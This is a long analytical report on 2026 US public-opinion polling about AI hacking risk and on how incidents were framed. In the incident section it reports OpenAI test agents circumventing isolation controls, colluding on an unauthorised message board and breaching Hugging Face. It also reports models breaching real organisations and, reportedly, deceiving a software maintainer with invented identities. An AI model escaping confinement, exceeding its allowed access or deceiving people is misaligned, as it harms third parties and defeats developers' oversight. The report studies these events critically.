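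Neither change is strong evidence of a shift in public fear. The 2026 question mentioned hospitals and power grids, which probably frighten people more than an unspecified cyberattack does. It also offered only three answers, with none for people unfamiliar with the subject. Among 2025 respondents who were familiar with it, 91% were concerned, almost the same share as in 2026.

The polls show that hacking ranks high among the dangers that people associate with AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos about risks from AI's growth. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), greater inequality (54%) or human extinction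 (33%). Most people in every party and age group saw a high risk of hacking. Hacking also came first in Verasight's June poll, but it was only three points ahead of biological and chemical weapons and four ahead of job losses, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

"AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean a criminal using a model or a model acting by itself. By October there had been news of both, so the 73% can't be read as a response to Mythos. But fewer people gave the strongest answer in this poll than expressed some concern in the older polls, so a rise or fall would be easier to see if ABC and its partners ask this question again.

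People can also rank only the dangers that pollsters list. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement, when the alarm in the press was still fresh. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* gave results for six areas, which did not include hacking. Among those polled, 63% thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation.

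### The same people, before and after

The best evidence of change comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The first round ended six days before Fortune reported the leaked draft about Mythos, and the second ended before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel therefore covers the months when Mythos was in the news but misses most of the alarm over the summer's incidents.

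Interviewing the same people matters because two separate samples always differ a little by chance, which can look like a change in opinion. Annenberg calculated the changes both for everyone in each round and for only the people who answered twice.

The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years fell 2.4 points, from 41.9% to 39.5% (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4). Among those who answered both times, it fell 1.4 points (interval −5.1 to +2.3). Opinion may have improved slightly, stayed the same or become a little more negative, but a rise of five or ten points in the negative share would not fit these results.

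Individual answers changed more than the totals did. The correlation between people's answers in the two rounds was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some people had become gloomier and others more hopeful, and some had probably just picked a neighbouring answer on the scale.

The panel could detect changes in opinion. Opposition to building new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, or 11.8 points before rounding, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. If the fear Mythos caused had led to this rise, the share expecting AI to harm the country should have gone up too. People also have reasons to object to data centres that are unrelated to hacking. For example, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions noise that angers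 neighbours.

There is also no sign in the panel that news about Mythos reached many people who normally ignore AI. In the first round, 78% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% in the second.

This evidence is limited because Annenberg did not repeat any question about hacking. Its closest question, asked only in the summer, was about AI's effect on "personal privacy and data security", which 69% expected to be negative and 6% positive. In February, 71% of Americans thought AI would make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). The two figures are almost equal, so they do not suggest a rise after Mythos. But Pew asked about people's own information and Annenberg about AI's effect over ten years, so the difference between the questions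 could hide a real change in opinion.

Opinion about AI in general may also be a poor guide to fear of hacking. In Verasight's June poll, 61% of people aged 65 and over were very concerned about AI attacks on infrastructure, compared with 42% of people under 30. Yet the younger group was slightly more likely to think that AI companies do more harm than good, by 38% to 33%. The Annenberg result therefore doesn't rule out a rise in fear of hacking while opinion of AI stayed the same.

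### Polls in the autumn

Worry about AI may have risen slightly by September. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two polls was about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. The September figure still deserves some attention because it was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March, but the next one could easily be lower.

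An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll gives slightly better evidence of a rise. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 73% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in a previous poll.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. These gaps are wide enough that a national average describes neither party well.

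Quinnipiac University's polls, by contrast, show no rise in concern about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The large rise therefore came before the announcement, and the figure stayed about the same through the announcement, the export controls and the summer's incidents. Comparing only April 2025 with September 2026 would show a nine-point rise, which could be mistaken for an effect of Mythos.

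| Question asked more than once | Earlier | Later | Does it show a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Yes, but before the announcement |
| Quinnipiac University: same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 40% (June–July 2026) | No |
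| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centres in own area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Yes |
| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Possibly chance |

The other autumn polls were each taken only once, so they don't show a trend. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

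The wording of a question can change a poll's result more than months of news. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction because of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll published about a week earlier, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The results differed because Quinnipiac included people who were "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen, while ABC counted only those who thought the risk was high. A headline writer could accurately quote either figure, whether to show public alarm or to play it down.

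### Had people heard of Mythos?

An announcement can frighten only people who hear about it, directly or secondhand. As of early October 2026, no pollster appears to have published a question about whether people had heard of Mythos, so any estimate of awareness has to rely on questions about the company that made it.

Anthropic was not well known before April. In a March 2026 Caltech survey of registered voters, 47% had heard of it, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for Google. In June, 51% of the adults in Verasight's poll had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and 9% of those who knew any AI tool had used Claude in the past month. Since people can know a company's name without knowing that it has withheld a model, the share who could have explained why Mythos mattered must have been well below half.

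The same Verasight poll comes closest to a direct answer. On 18 and 19 June, a week after US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine "whether the model is safe", the government or Anthropic. The published question doesn't name the model, but the timing suggests it was about that dispute. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

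Low awareness could explain why the Annenberg panel shows no visible change. If a fifth of adults had heard of Mythos by June, and the news led one in ten of them to start expecting AI to harm the country, the national figure would have risen by two points, which is too small a rise for the panel to rule out. If everyone had heard the news and reacted in the same way, the figure would have risen by ten points, which the panel does rule out, unless something else made people more hopeful at the same time. The lack of visible change is therefore compatible with either a strong effect on a few people or a very small effect on everyone.

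By September, news about AI danger was reaching many more people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. People may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, especially when a pollster has just described the story to them. That news was also about losing control of AI, a wider subject than the software flaws Anthropic had announced in April.

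### Why the polls can't identify a cause

Even a clear rise in September would not show what had caused it. Since March, Americans had heard about Mythos and the officials' meetings with the banks, and then about AI agents from OpenAI breaking into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. Some communities were fighting data centres, and an election was approaching. Each person's answer to a poll question would combine the effects of whichever of these things they had noticed.

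When a poll asks whether AI is developing too fast, someone who fears for the power grid after reading Thomas Friedman's column can give the same answer as someone worried about jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night, and he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody.

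Comparing people who had heard about an announcement with people who had not would not solve this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In the summer round of the Annenberg survey, 47% of people who never used AI had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of the heaviest users. Among non-users, 54% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who like AI probably both use it and read about it, so these figures are not good evidence that hearing about AI reassures people.

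One way to separate the causes is to survey the same people shortly before and after an announcement, asking the same question about hacking each time and also asking what they had heard. That would at least show whether people who noticed the news changed their answers more than those who did not. The timing is hard to arrange because companies don't warn pollsters of their announcements, but a panel that answers questions every week would work.

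The other way is to show some people Anthropic's Mythos announcement and others an unrelated text, then ask both groups how worried they are about hacking. Snider and colleagues did something similar with simulated television reports in Israel. Such an experiment would measure how the announcement can affect people who read it, while a panel would measure its effect on the whole country, where most people probably never read it.

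Anthropic is well placed to fill part of the gap. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 51,993 Americans, recruited through YouGov, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. The first round predates Mythos, so a second with the same questions could show changes too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Anthropic is not a neutral party, though, and a large sample reduces chance error without correcting any bias in the choice of questions. The survey would be more useful if outsiders could add questions.

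### Who answers the polls, and who pays

Differences in whom pollsters survey and how they recruit them also limit the comparisons. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, which invites people at random, so the margins of error have their usual meaning. The ABC poll used KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits in a similar way. Verasight recruits some people through random addresses and text messages and others through online advertising, then weights the results to match the population. Fox News and Caltech surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

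Two polls that recruited people by different methods can differ by several points with no change in opinion, even if neither poll is wrong. This is another reason to trust a repeated question more than a collection of headlines. It also weakens the comparison between the 2021 poll and those of 2025 and 2026, though all of them found most people worried.

The polls also had different sponsors. News organisations paid for several of them and tend to ask about whatever is in the news. Reuters and Ipsos, for example, asked in September about the calls for a slowdown. People asked about AI disaster in a month when it is in the news will sound more preoccupied with it than people asked about prices. Those who answer "very concerned" may be sincere and still not have thought about the subject that week until a pollster raised it.

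### Practitioners are worried too, but also hopeful

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The respondents included current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, and nearly a quarter had served in government for 20 years or more.

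Most of the practitioners (57%) expected AI to shift the balance towards cyber attackers in the near term, but 88% also expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence. Both can be true if attackers use the new tools first and defenders catch up, which is close to what Anthropic's researchers forecast in April. The polls of the public had questions about how worried people were about AI attacks, or how high the risk was, but none about AI finding and fixing flaws. Some of the difference between an anxious public and more balanced practitioners may therefore come from the questions they were asked.

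The practitioners accepted the main claim about capability. Of those who answered, 92% thought that today's AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities by themselves faster than experts can. Fifty-two per cent rated finding flaws and turning them into weapons a critical risk, a larger share than for any other cyber risk. These results support Anthropic's announcement less than they appear to, because the survey began three weeks after it. Some respondents may have tested such models, but others were probably relying on the announcement and press coverage, like everyone else.

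In open-ended answers, most of the practitioners expected AI to increase the speed and number of attacks on poorly defended infrastructure, but not to invent wholly new kinds of attack. The test results fit that expectation better than Friedman's picture of a child taking down the power grid after school.

Both the practitioners and the public were concerned about people deliberately misusing AI. Among the practitioners, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats that AI poses to American security. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of the public were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. The practitioners were also concerned about agents. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI in cyberspace, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how people had built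 and set up the system.

The survey is better evidence of what well-connected specialists think than of what the whole profession thinks. A larger sample doesn't reduce bias if the institute mostly reaches people who already take AI seriously, and 93% of these respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Yet in the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, describe the sample size as designed to avoid too much bias in either direction. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true share expecting an advantage for attackers could be anywhere from 48% to 66%. The range would be wider if only the cyber specialists answered that question.

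The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The think tank states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the hopeful answers about defence suggest that the questions allowed for optimism. But Shanahan and Reiner write that every finding assumes AI could be "extraordinarily powerful", so a practitioner who doubted that may have found the questionnaire hard to answer. The survey also had no earlier round, so it can't show whether Mythos changed practitioners' minds, just as the polls can't show whether it changed the public's.

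## How were real incidents involving AI agents reported?

Before July 2026, most warnings were about what a model had done in a test or might do later. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company. Other AI laboratories then disclosed that their models had entered outside systems. In October, attackers spoiled the food in about 700 French shops by turning up the temperature of the refrigerators. Some commentators treated these incidents as one story about AI, although by mid-November nobody had published evidence that AI was used in the French attack.

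### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents left the environment set up to confine them and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they no longer worked.

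OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies may well have worked together afterwards, but the title left out that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By 26 August the company's wording was much plainer. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. Several models with reduced safeguards took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

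OpenAI also changed its description of the models' behavior. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, the company said they had acted without malicious intent and "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August it called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can try to solve a problem in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. But the July description makes the models sound overeager, while in August OpenAI admitted that something had gone wrong with the models themselves.

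The July article in Fortune went further than OpenAI had, with a subheading that began "The AI didn't know it was hacking". A lack of malice does not show whether the model represented its actions as hacking. The article's better evidence came from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously.

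Fortune reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. A month later, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

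METR also reported that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. AFP put the 700 in its headline. Each agent was one running copy of a model, so the figure does not mean that 700 different systems each decided to attack. The figure still shows that the separation between the agents had failed on a large scale and that they could divide up the work.

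OpenAI limited the scope of the independent investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report traced the behaviour back more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Outsiders therefore did not examine the weeks in which staff could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's account of those weeks is embarrassing to the company, which is a reason to believe it but not to assume it is complete.

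### Rogue agents or careless people?

In August, Fortune called the episode a "rogue AI incident". Some writers responded by blaming the people involved. *Mishmash* (2026), on the small American blog A Plebe's Site, treated the AI's hacking ability as a legitimate concern but called its escape "overblown", because the developers had negligently failed to keep their test systems physically separate from the internet. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode complained that such coverage convinces people that AI "genuinely has a mind of its own", but accepted that this was technically the first fully autonomous AI hack and called it an important milestone.

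The reports of 26 August gave the second view considerable support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's failure to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security managers, focused on gaps in monitoring and governance.

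Negligence explains why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried. OpenAI did have controls meant to keep the models off the internet, and the models got round them. Better controls might have stopped them, but an organisation that relied on controls alone would need them to hold against every later and more capable model. OpenAI concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) therefore set out stricter network access, closer monitoring, a stronger incident response process and changes to model training.

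The word "rogue" has the opposite fault. It makes the agents sound like rebels and draws attention away from the staff who overlooked weeks of warnings. It can lead readers to ask whether the agents can be switched off, when the more useful question after the August reports was who had been monitoring them.

The technical report also argues that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, customers can take some comfort from it. It also means that the company was running one of its most capable models with less protection than the public version has. Tests with the safeguards on would understate what the model can do, but running without them makes the test environment the place where a failure does the most harm.

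OpenAI amended its account several times between July and August. It added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, that its Astra model was not involved, and that incidents at two outside testers, UK AISI and the company Irregular, were separate. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a sign of failed reporting as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when. OpenAI dated its updates at the top of the original page. Anthropic had done something similar when it corrected its article on GTG-1002 the day after publishing it. In both cases, though, a correction on the company's website reaches only the people who go back to it.

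### What "misconfigured" leaves out

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported three victims. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April, and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

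"Misconfigured" means that somebody set the test up wrongly. The word is a complete frame in Entman's terms: the problem is a setting, the cause is a slip, the matter is not very serious, and the remedy is to correct the setting. Anthropic had explained the leak of the Mythos draft in much the same way in March, when it blamed "human error" in its blog software.

The word may well be accurate. If a company tells a model to attack a practice target and accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, the model can follow its instructions and still attack the wrong target. That would be a different failure from the one at OpenAI, where the agents got past working controls. But a wrong setting explains how the models could reach real organisations, not why they carried on once they were inside or why the public heard at the end of July about tests that went back to April.

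Attributing an incident to a misconfiguration also offers little reassurance, because people misconfigure systems constantly. Anthropic has more experience of testing hacking models than almost anyone, and if specialists get the settings wrong, the banks, schools and hospitals that are starting to use agents probably will too. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Mother Jones in *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well".

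An article that Neyrat (2026) forwarded to the nettime mailing list on 18 August described the same events quite differently. It said that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all "broken out" and reached the open web, and that the first three companies had each reported that their models went on to hack other firms. According to the article, the behaviour had "crossed the line from unsettling to dangerous", and people had noticed only afterwards.

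The article's phrase "broken out" fits OpenAI's case better than a test that somebody left open by mistake, so it makes several kinds of failure sound like one. But the article also reports that some of the models tried to deceive real people, which the word "misconfigured" obscures. They sent emails containing malware or invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting harmful changes. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test, so it hardly matters to that person whether a wrong setting was the cause. However, an article forwarded to a mailing list is weak evidence for these details, and Meta's case in particular needs a better source.

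The Associated Press reported that another breach involving OpenAI, of an Australian health department's website, happened in September. When such a breach is disclosed matters more than how it is described, because a health department cannot check its records or warn patients until it knows that somebody has been inside, and in these cases the laboratory may be the only one that knows. A company that describes an intrusion as a testing error has an easy excuse to treat it as an internal matter until the investigation is over. Hugging Face was lucky because it found the intruders itself.

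### Seven hundred French shops

The third case began as an ordinary cyberattack. Early on 12 October, attackers took control of refrigeration in shops across France, ran long defrosting cycles and raised temperatures to as much as 50°C. The finance minister told parliament that about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets were affected, and the government later counted at least 15 fires. The Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in one day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026).

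The first accounts focused on old equipment. Danfoss, a Danish company that made many of the controllers, told AFP that most of them no longer received security updates, according to CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets*. An American agency had warned twice in 2025 about flaws in one Danfoss system. On the day of the attack, a French researcher found 1,590 Danfoss systems in France that anyone could reach over the internet, according to Inc. Russia.

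Experts disagreed about who was responsible. François Deruty, a former operations director of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Los Angeles Times that the attacker could be anyone from a state to a disgruntled student. Kevin Tellier of the French security firm Synacktiv said in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this".

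Press coverage mentioned AI almost immediately. *Napad na hladilne sisteme sprožil preplah zaradi prehranske varnosti*, a report on the Slovenian site 24ur that drew on Politico, described the attack as part of a wave of cybercrime that experts say AI is strengthening. In Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thought it plausible that AI-powered attacks could hit essential services within a year. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption with cash, drinking water and backup power, the kind of practical advice that company announcements rarely include. The article acknowledged that there was no confirmed evidence of AI in the French attack, and that taking over a refrigerator does not show that anyone could take over an electricity grid.

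Inc. Russia reported that nobody knew whether the attackers had used AI, but its article concluded in the next paragraph that the incident showed the real risks of AI as a tool for cyberattacks.

### Lawson's case study, checked

Gary Marcus thought the Mythos announcement was overblown in April, but by October he was among those raising the alarm. On 22 October he published a post titled "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". He listed several recent reports as signs that his earlier prediction of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity" had come true, and wrote that agents "may have" facilitated the attacks on French refrigerators.

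The next day, Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, applied his four tactics of cyber-doom rhetoric to Marcus's post. He found conflation because Marcus had put AI incidents, other hacking, deepfakes and AI's effects on education under one heading. He considered the phrase "may have been facilitated" strategic ambiguity because it invited readers to complete the accusation, and he considered citing the refrigerators at all to be appropriation. Marcus had supported the sentence with a link to Wikipedia's page on the attack, but Lawson found no mention of AI agents there.

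The charge of conflation holds up best, and the bank story supports it more strongly than Lawson does. Mother Jones explains that the reports behind the story were mostly about customers who had given an AI assistant their login details, often against the bank's rules. Some of those assistants did things their users had not asked for, and one senior bank official said it was hard to tell an authorised agent from one that had gone wrong. That is a problem for banks, but "taking hits" suggests attackers, and most of these agents had logged in with passwords that customers gave them.

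Strategic ambiguity is harder to prove. Lawson's definition includes manipulating a message so that different audiences hear what they expect, but a writer might also use a cautious "may have" because he is unsure. Still, Marcus gave no evidence for the possibility, so he had no reason to include it in a list of things that had happened.

Lawson's other example was an Associated Press story, which he called a textbook case of appropriation. The story acknowledged that AI's role was unclear, then quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who linked advances in AI to a rise in cyber incidents. Chandrasekaran added that the attack might have resulted from an AI laboratory's experiment, like OpenAI's breach in Australia. Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* includes his remarks, but Boston 25 News' *Cyberattacks hit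 European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*, also from the Associated Press, doesn't mention AI. Whether readers saw the attack linked to AI therefore depended on which version their local outlet printed.

Chandrasekaran's idea was not absurd in October, since laboratories had admitted to several accidents of that kind. But one could suggest the same about any unexplained intrusion, and a news agency gives the suggestion some weight by printing it. Lawson also counts Chandrasekaran's prediction of more attacks as determinism. This seems unfair, because one can expect more attacks without assuming that they will succeed whatever defenders do.

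Lawson countered these claims with a Politico report in which experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices "needlessly exposed to the internet". Other summaries of the report agree, but they include a detail that slightly supports Marcus. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, Claroty, the security company that had found the earlier Danfoss flaws, used AI to reproduce them in 28 minutes for $6. G4Food's *Securitatea alimentară depinde tot mai mult de IT, învechit* points out that this does not show that the attackers worked the same way. The people running the test already knew what they were looking for, and their findings had been public for over a year. The test does show that AI can make an old, published flaw very cheap to use, which is roughly what the tests of Mythos Preview and its rivals had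 suggested about known flaws in general.

The attack's simplicity was weaker evidence against AI use than many people assumed. Even if a teenager could have carried it out without AI, the attacker might still have used AI to save time.

### Iran, and then a "Chinese model"

On 9 November the French government accused Iran of the refrigerator hacks. A joint report by its intelligence and cyber agencies named Shahid Kaveh, a unit the report linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Korea Times, lists the evidence as the digital infrastructure the attackers had used, similarities to other intrusions, and traces of Farsi. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) adds a connection to a propaganda outlet. None of this evidence concerns AI. Reuters' sources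 said Microsoft had privately linked the sabotage to Iran at least two weeks earlier, so some investigators already had a human suspect at around the time Marcus and Lawson were arguing about agents.

There is some doubt about the attribution, since Iran denies it and attackers can plant traces of a language. In Truthdig's *Unfriendly Ghosts in All the Machines*, the former Iranian diplomat Mehrdad Khonsari asked why Iran would do this in the middle of delicate negotiations with the United States, but his question about motive doesn't answer the technical evidence. The article also mentions cash machine failures, grounded aircraft and faults at Microsoft, with the caveat that nobody knows of any connection. JPMorgan Chase had blamed its own trouble on a minor software bug.

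Three days after the French announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent revived the link to AI, saying of the attack in a speech, "That was a Chinese model," according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He also mentioned 150 grocery stores, whereas the French had counted about 700 sites.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Claim about AI in the French attack | Support offered |
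|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Chandrasekaran, to the Associated Press | Possible, perhaps through a laboratory's experiment | OpenAI's breach in Australia |
| By 23 October | Experts, to Politico | Traditional methods most likely | Exposed devices |
| 22 October | Marcus | Agents "may have" facilitated it | Wikipedia page that, on Lawson's reading, did not mention them |
| 9 November | French government | Blamed Iran; published grounds do not concern AI | Infrastructure, similar intrusions, traces of Farsi |
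| 12 November | Bessent | Iran used a Chinese model | None published |

The claim about AI became firmer between October and November, but the public evidence for it did not change. Bessent may have had intelligence that he could not share, and the French findings don't rule out that Iranian hackers used a Chinese model. But he was days away from talks with China about AI, and the claim suited the American side. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, correctly objected that he had offered no public technical evidence, though the newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so.

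Bessent's more general remark that Chinese models are dangerous because they lack "guardrails" is at least partly right, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had shown.

The French supermarket attack also became background to AI policy. President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, researchers and heads of laboratories to discuss AI security, and Asianet Newsable's *Macron Gathers Global Leaders to Address Rising AI Security Threats* presented the meeting as following the attack. The participants agreed on independent assessments of advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable. Those measures suit the Hugging Face intrusion quite well but would not have protected an obsolete refrigerator controller on the open internet. ANSSI advised shops to put such devices behind a protected connection, install updates and change the passwords, and China's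 Ministry of State Security gave its citizens much the same advice.

### What became of the earlier warnings

The Hugging Face intrusion supported the spring's warnings by showing that models could break into real networks outside the laboratory. In April the British testers could show only that Mythos Preview took over undefended simulated networks. In July models of a similar generation compromised Hugging Face's working systems. One success does not show how often such attacks would succeed, and few attackers could run hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards.

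The same incident weakened the case for restricted release. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face, so Project Glasswing's method, even applied perfectly, would not have prevented the attack. Most of the public warnings had been about the wrong people getting hold of a dangerous model, but in this case the company using the model was the one that made it.

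People who already distrusted the warnings could fit the Hugging Face intrusion into their existing view. Townhall's September column *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) described it as one of the events behind a convenient panic before the midterm elections, and compared it to the failed "population bomb" predictions of famine. The comparison is weak because the intrusion actually happened. The column is more persuasive when it criticizes AI executives for warning of disaster while, in OpenAI's case, resisting legal liability for harm their products cause.

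The French attack, in which hundreds of refrigerators failed in one night, came six weeks after a late August open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and others forecast that AI-driven attacks would spread within months. Without evidence that AI was used, the attack does not confirm that forecast. Even if Bessent turns out to be right that AI was involved, a teenager could have carried out the attack by hand, so it would show only that AI was convenient. The attack does support the letter's advice on protecting old systems that their owners cannot easily replace.

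The three cases offer little evidence about criminals, because laboratory staff started the agents in the first two and France blames a state for the third. Evidence about criminals comes from other reports, such as one by BleepingComputer, cited by Inc. Russia, that hackers had used an AI tool and Claude agents to attack South Korean banks. Bjørn Watne, Interpol's head of information security, told CNBC that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks by letting attackers go after more victims at once, but he called this an evolution rather than a revolution.

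## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

AI companies sell the models they warn about, and by the autumn of 2026 many critics had concluded that the warnings were part of the marketing. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones complained that when a new "catastrophe" arrives he can't tell whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

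The charge has four steps:

- Telling people that a model is dangerous also tells them that it is powerful.
- Giving the model only to selected users makes other people want it more.
- Fear brings the company customers, investors and rules that suit it.
- The public should therefore discount the warning.

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if the company would have issued the same warning about a harmless model.

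### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an online essay in February 2021. The essay, whose title Vice gives as "You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", is about critics, not companies. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended it and summarised criti-hype as work that magnifies a new technology's imagined dangers, "feeding on and mirroring the hype" of its advocates. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds has accepted the seller's claim that the app is extraordinarily persuasive.

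Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which isn't hurting anyone.

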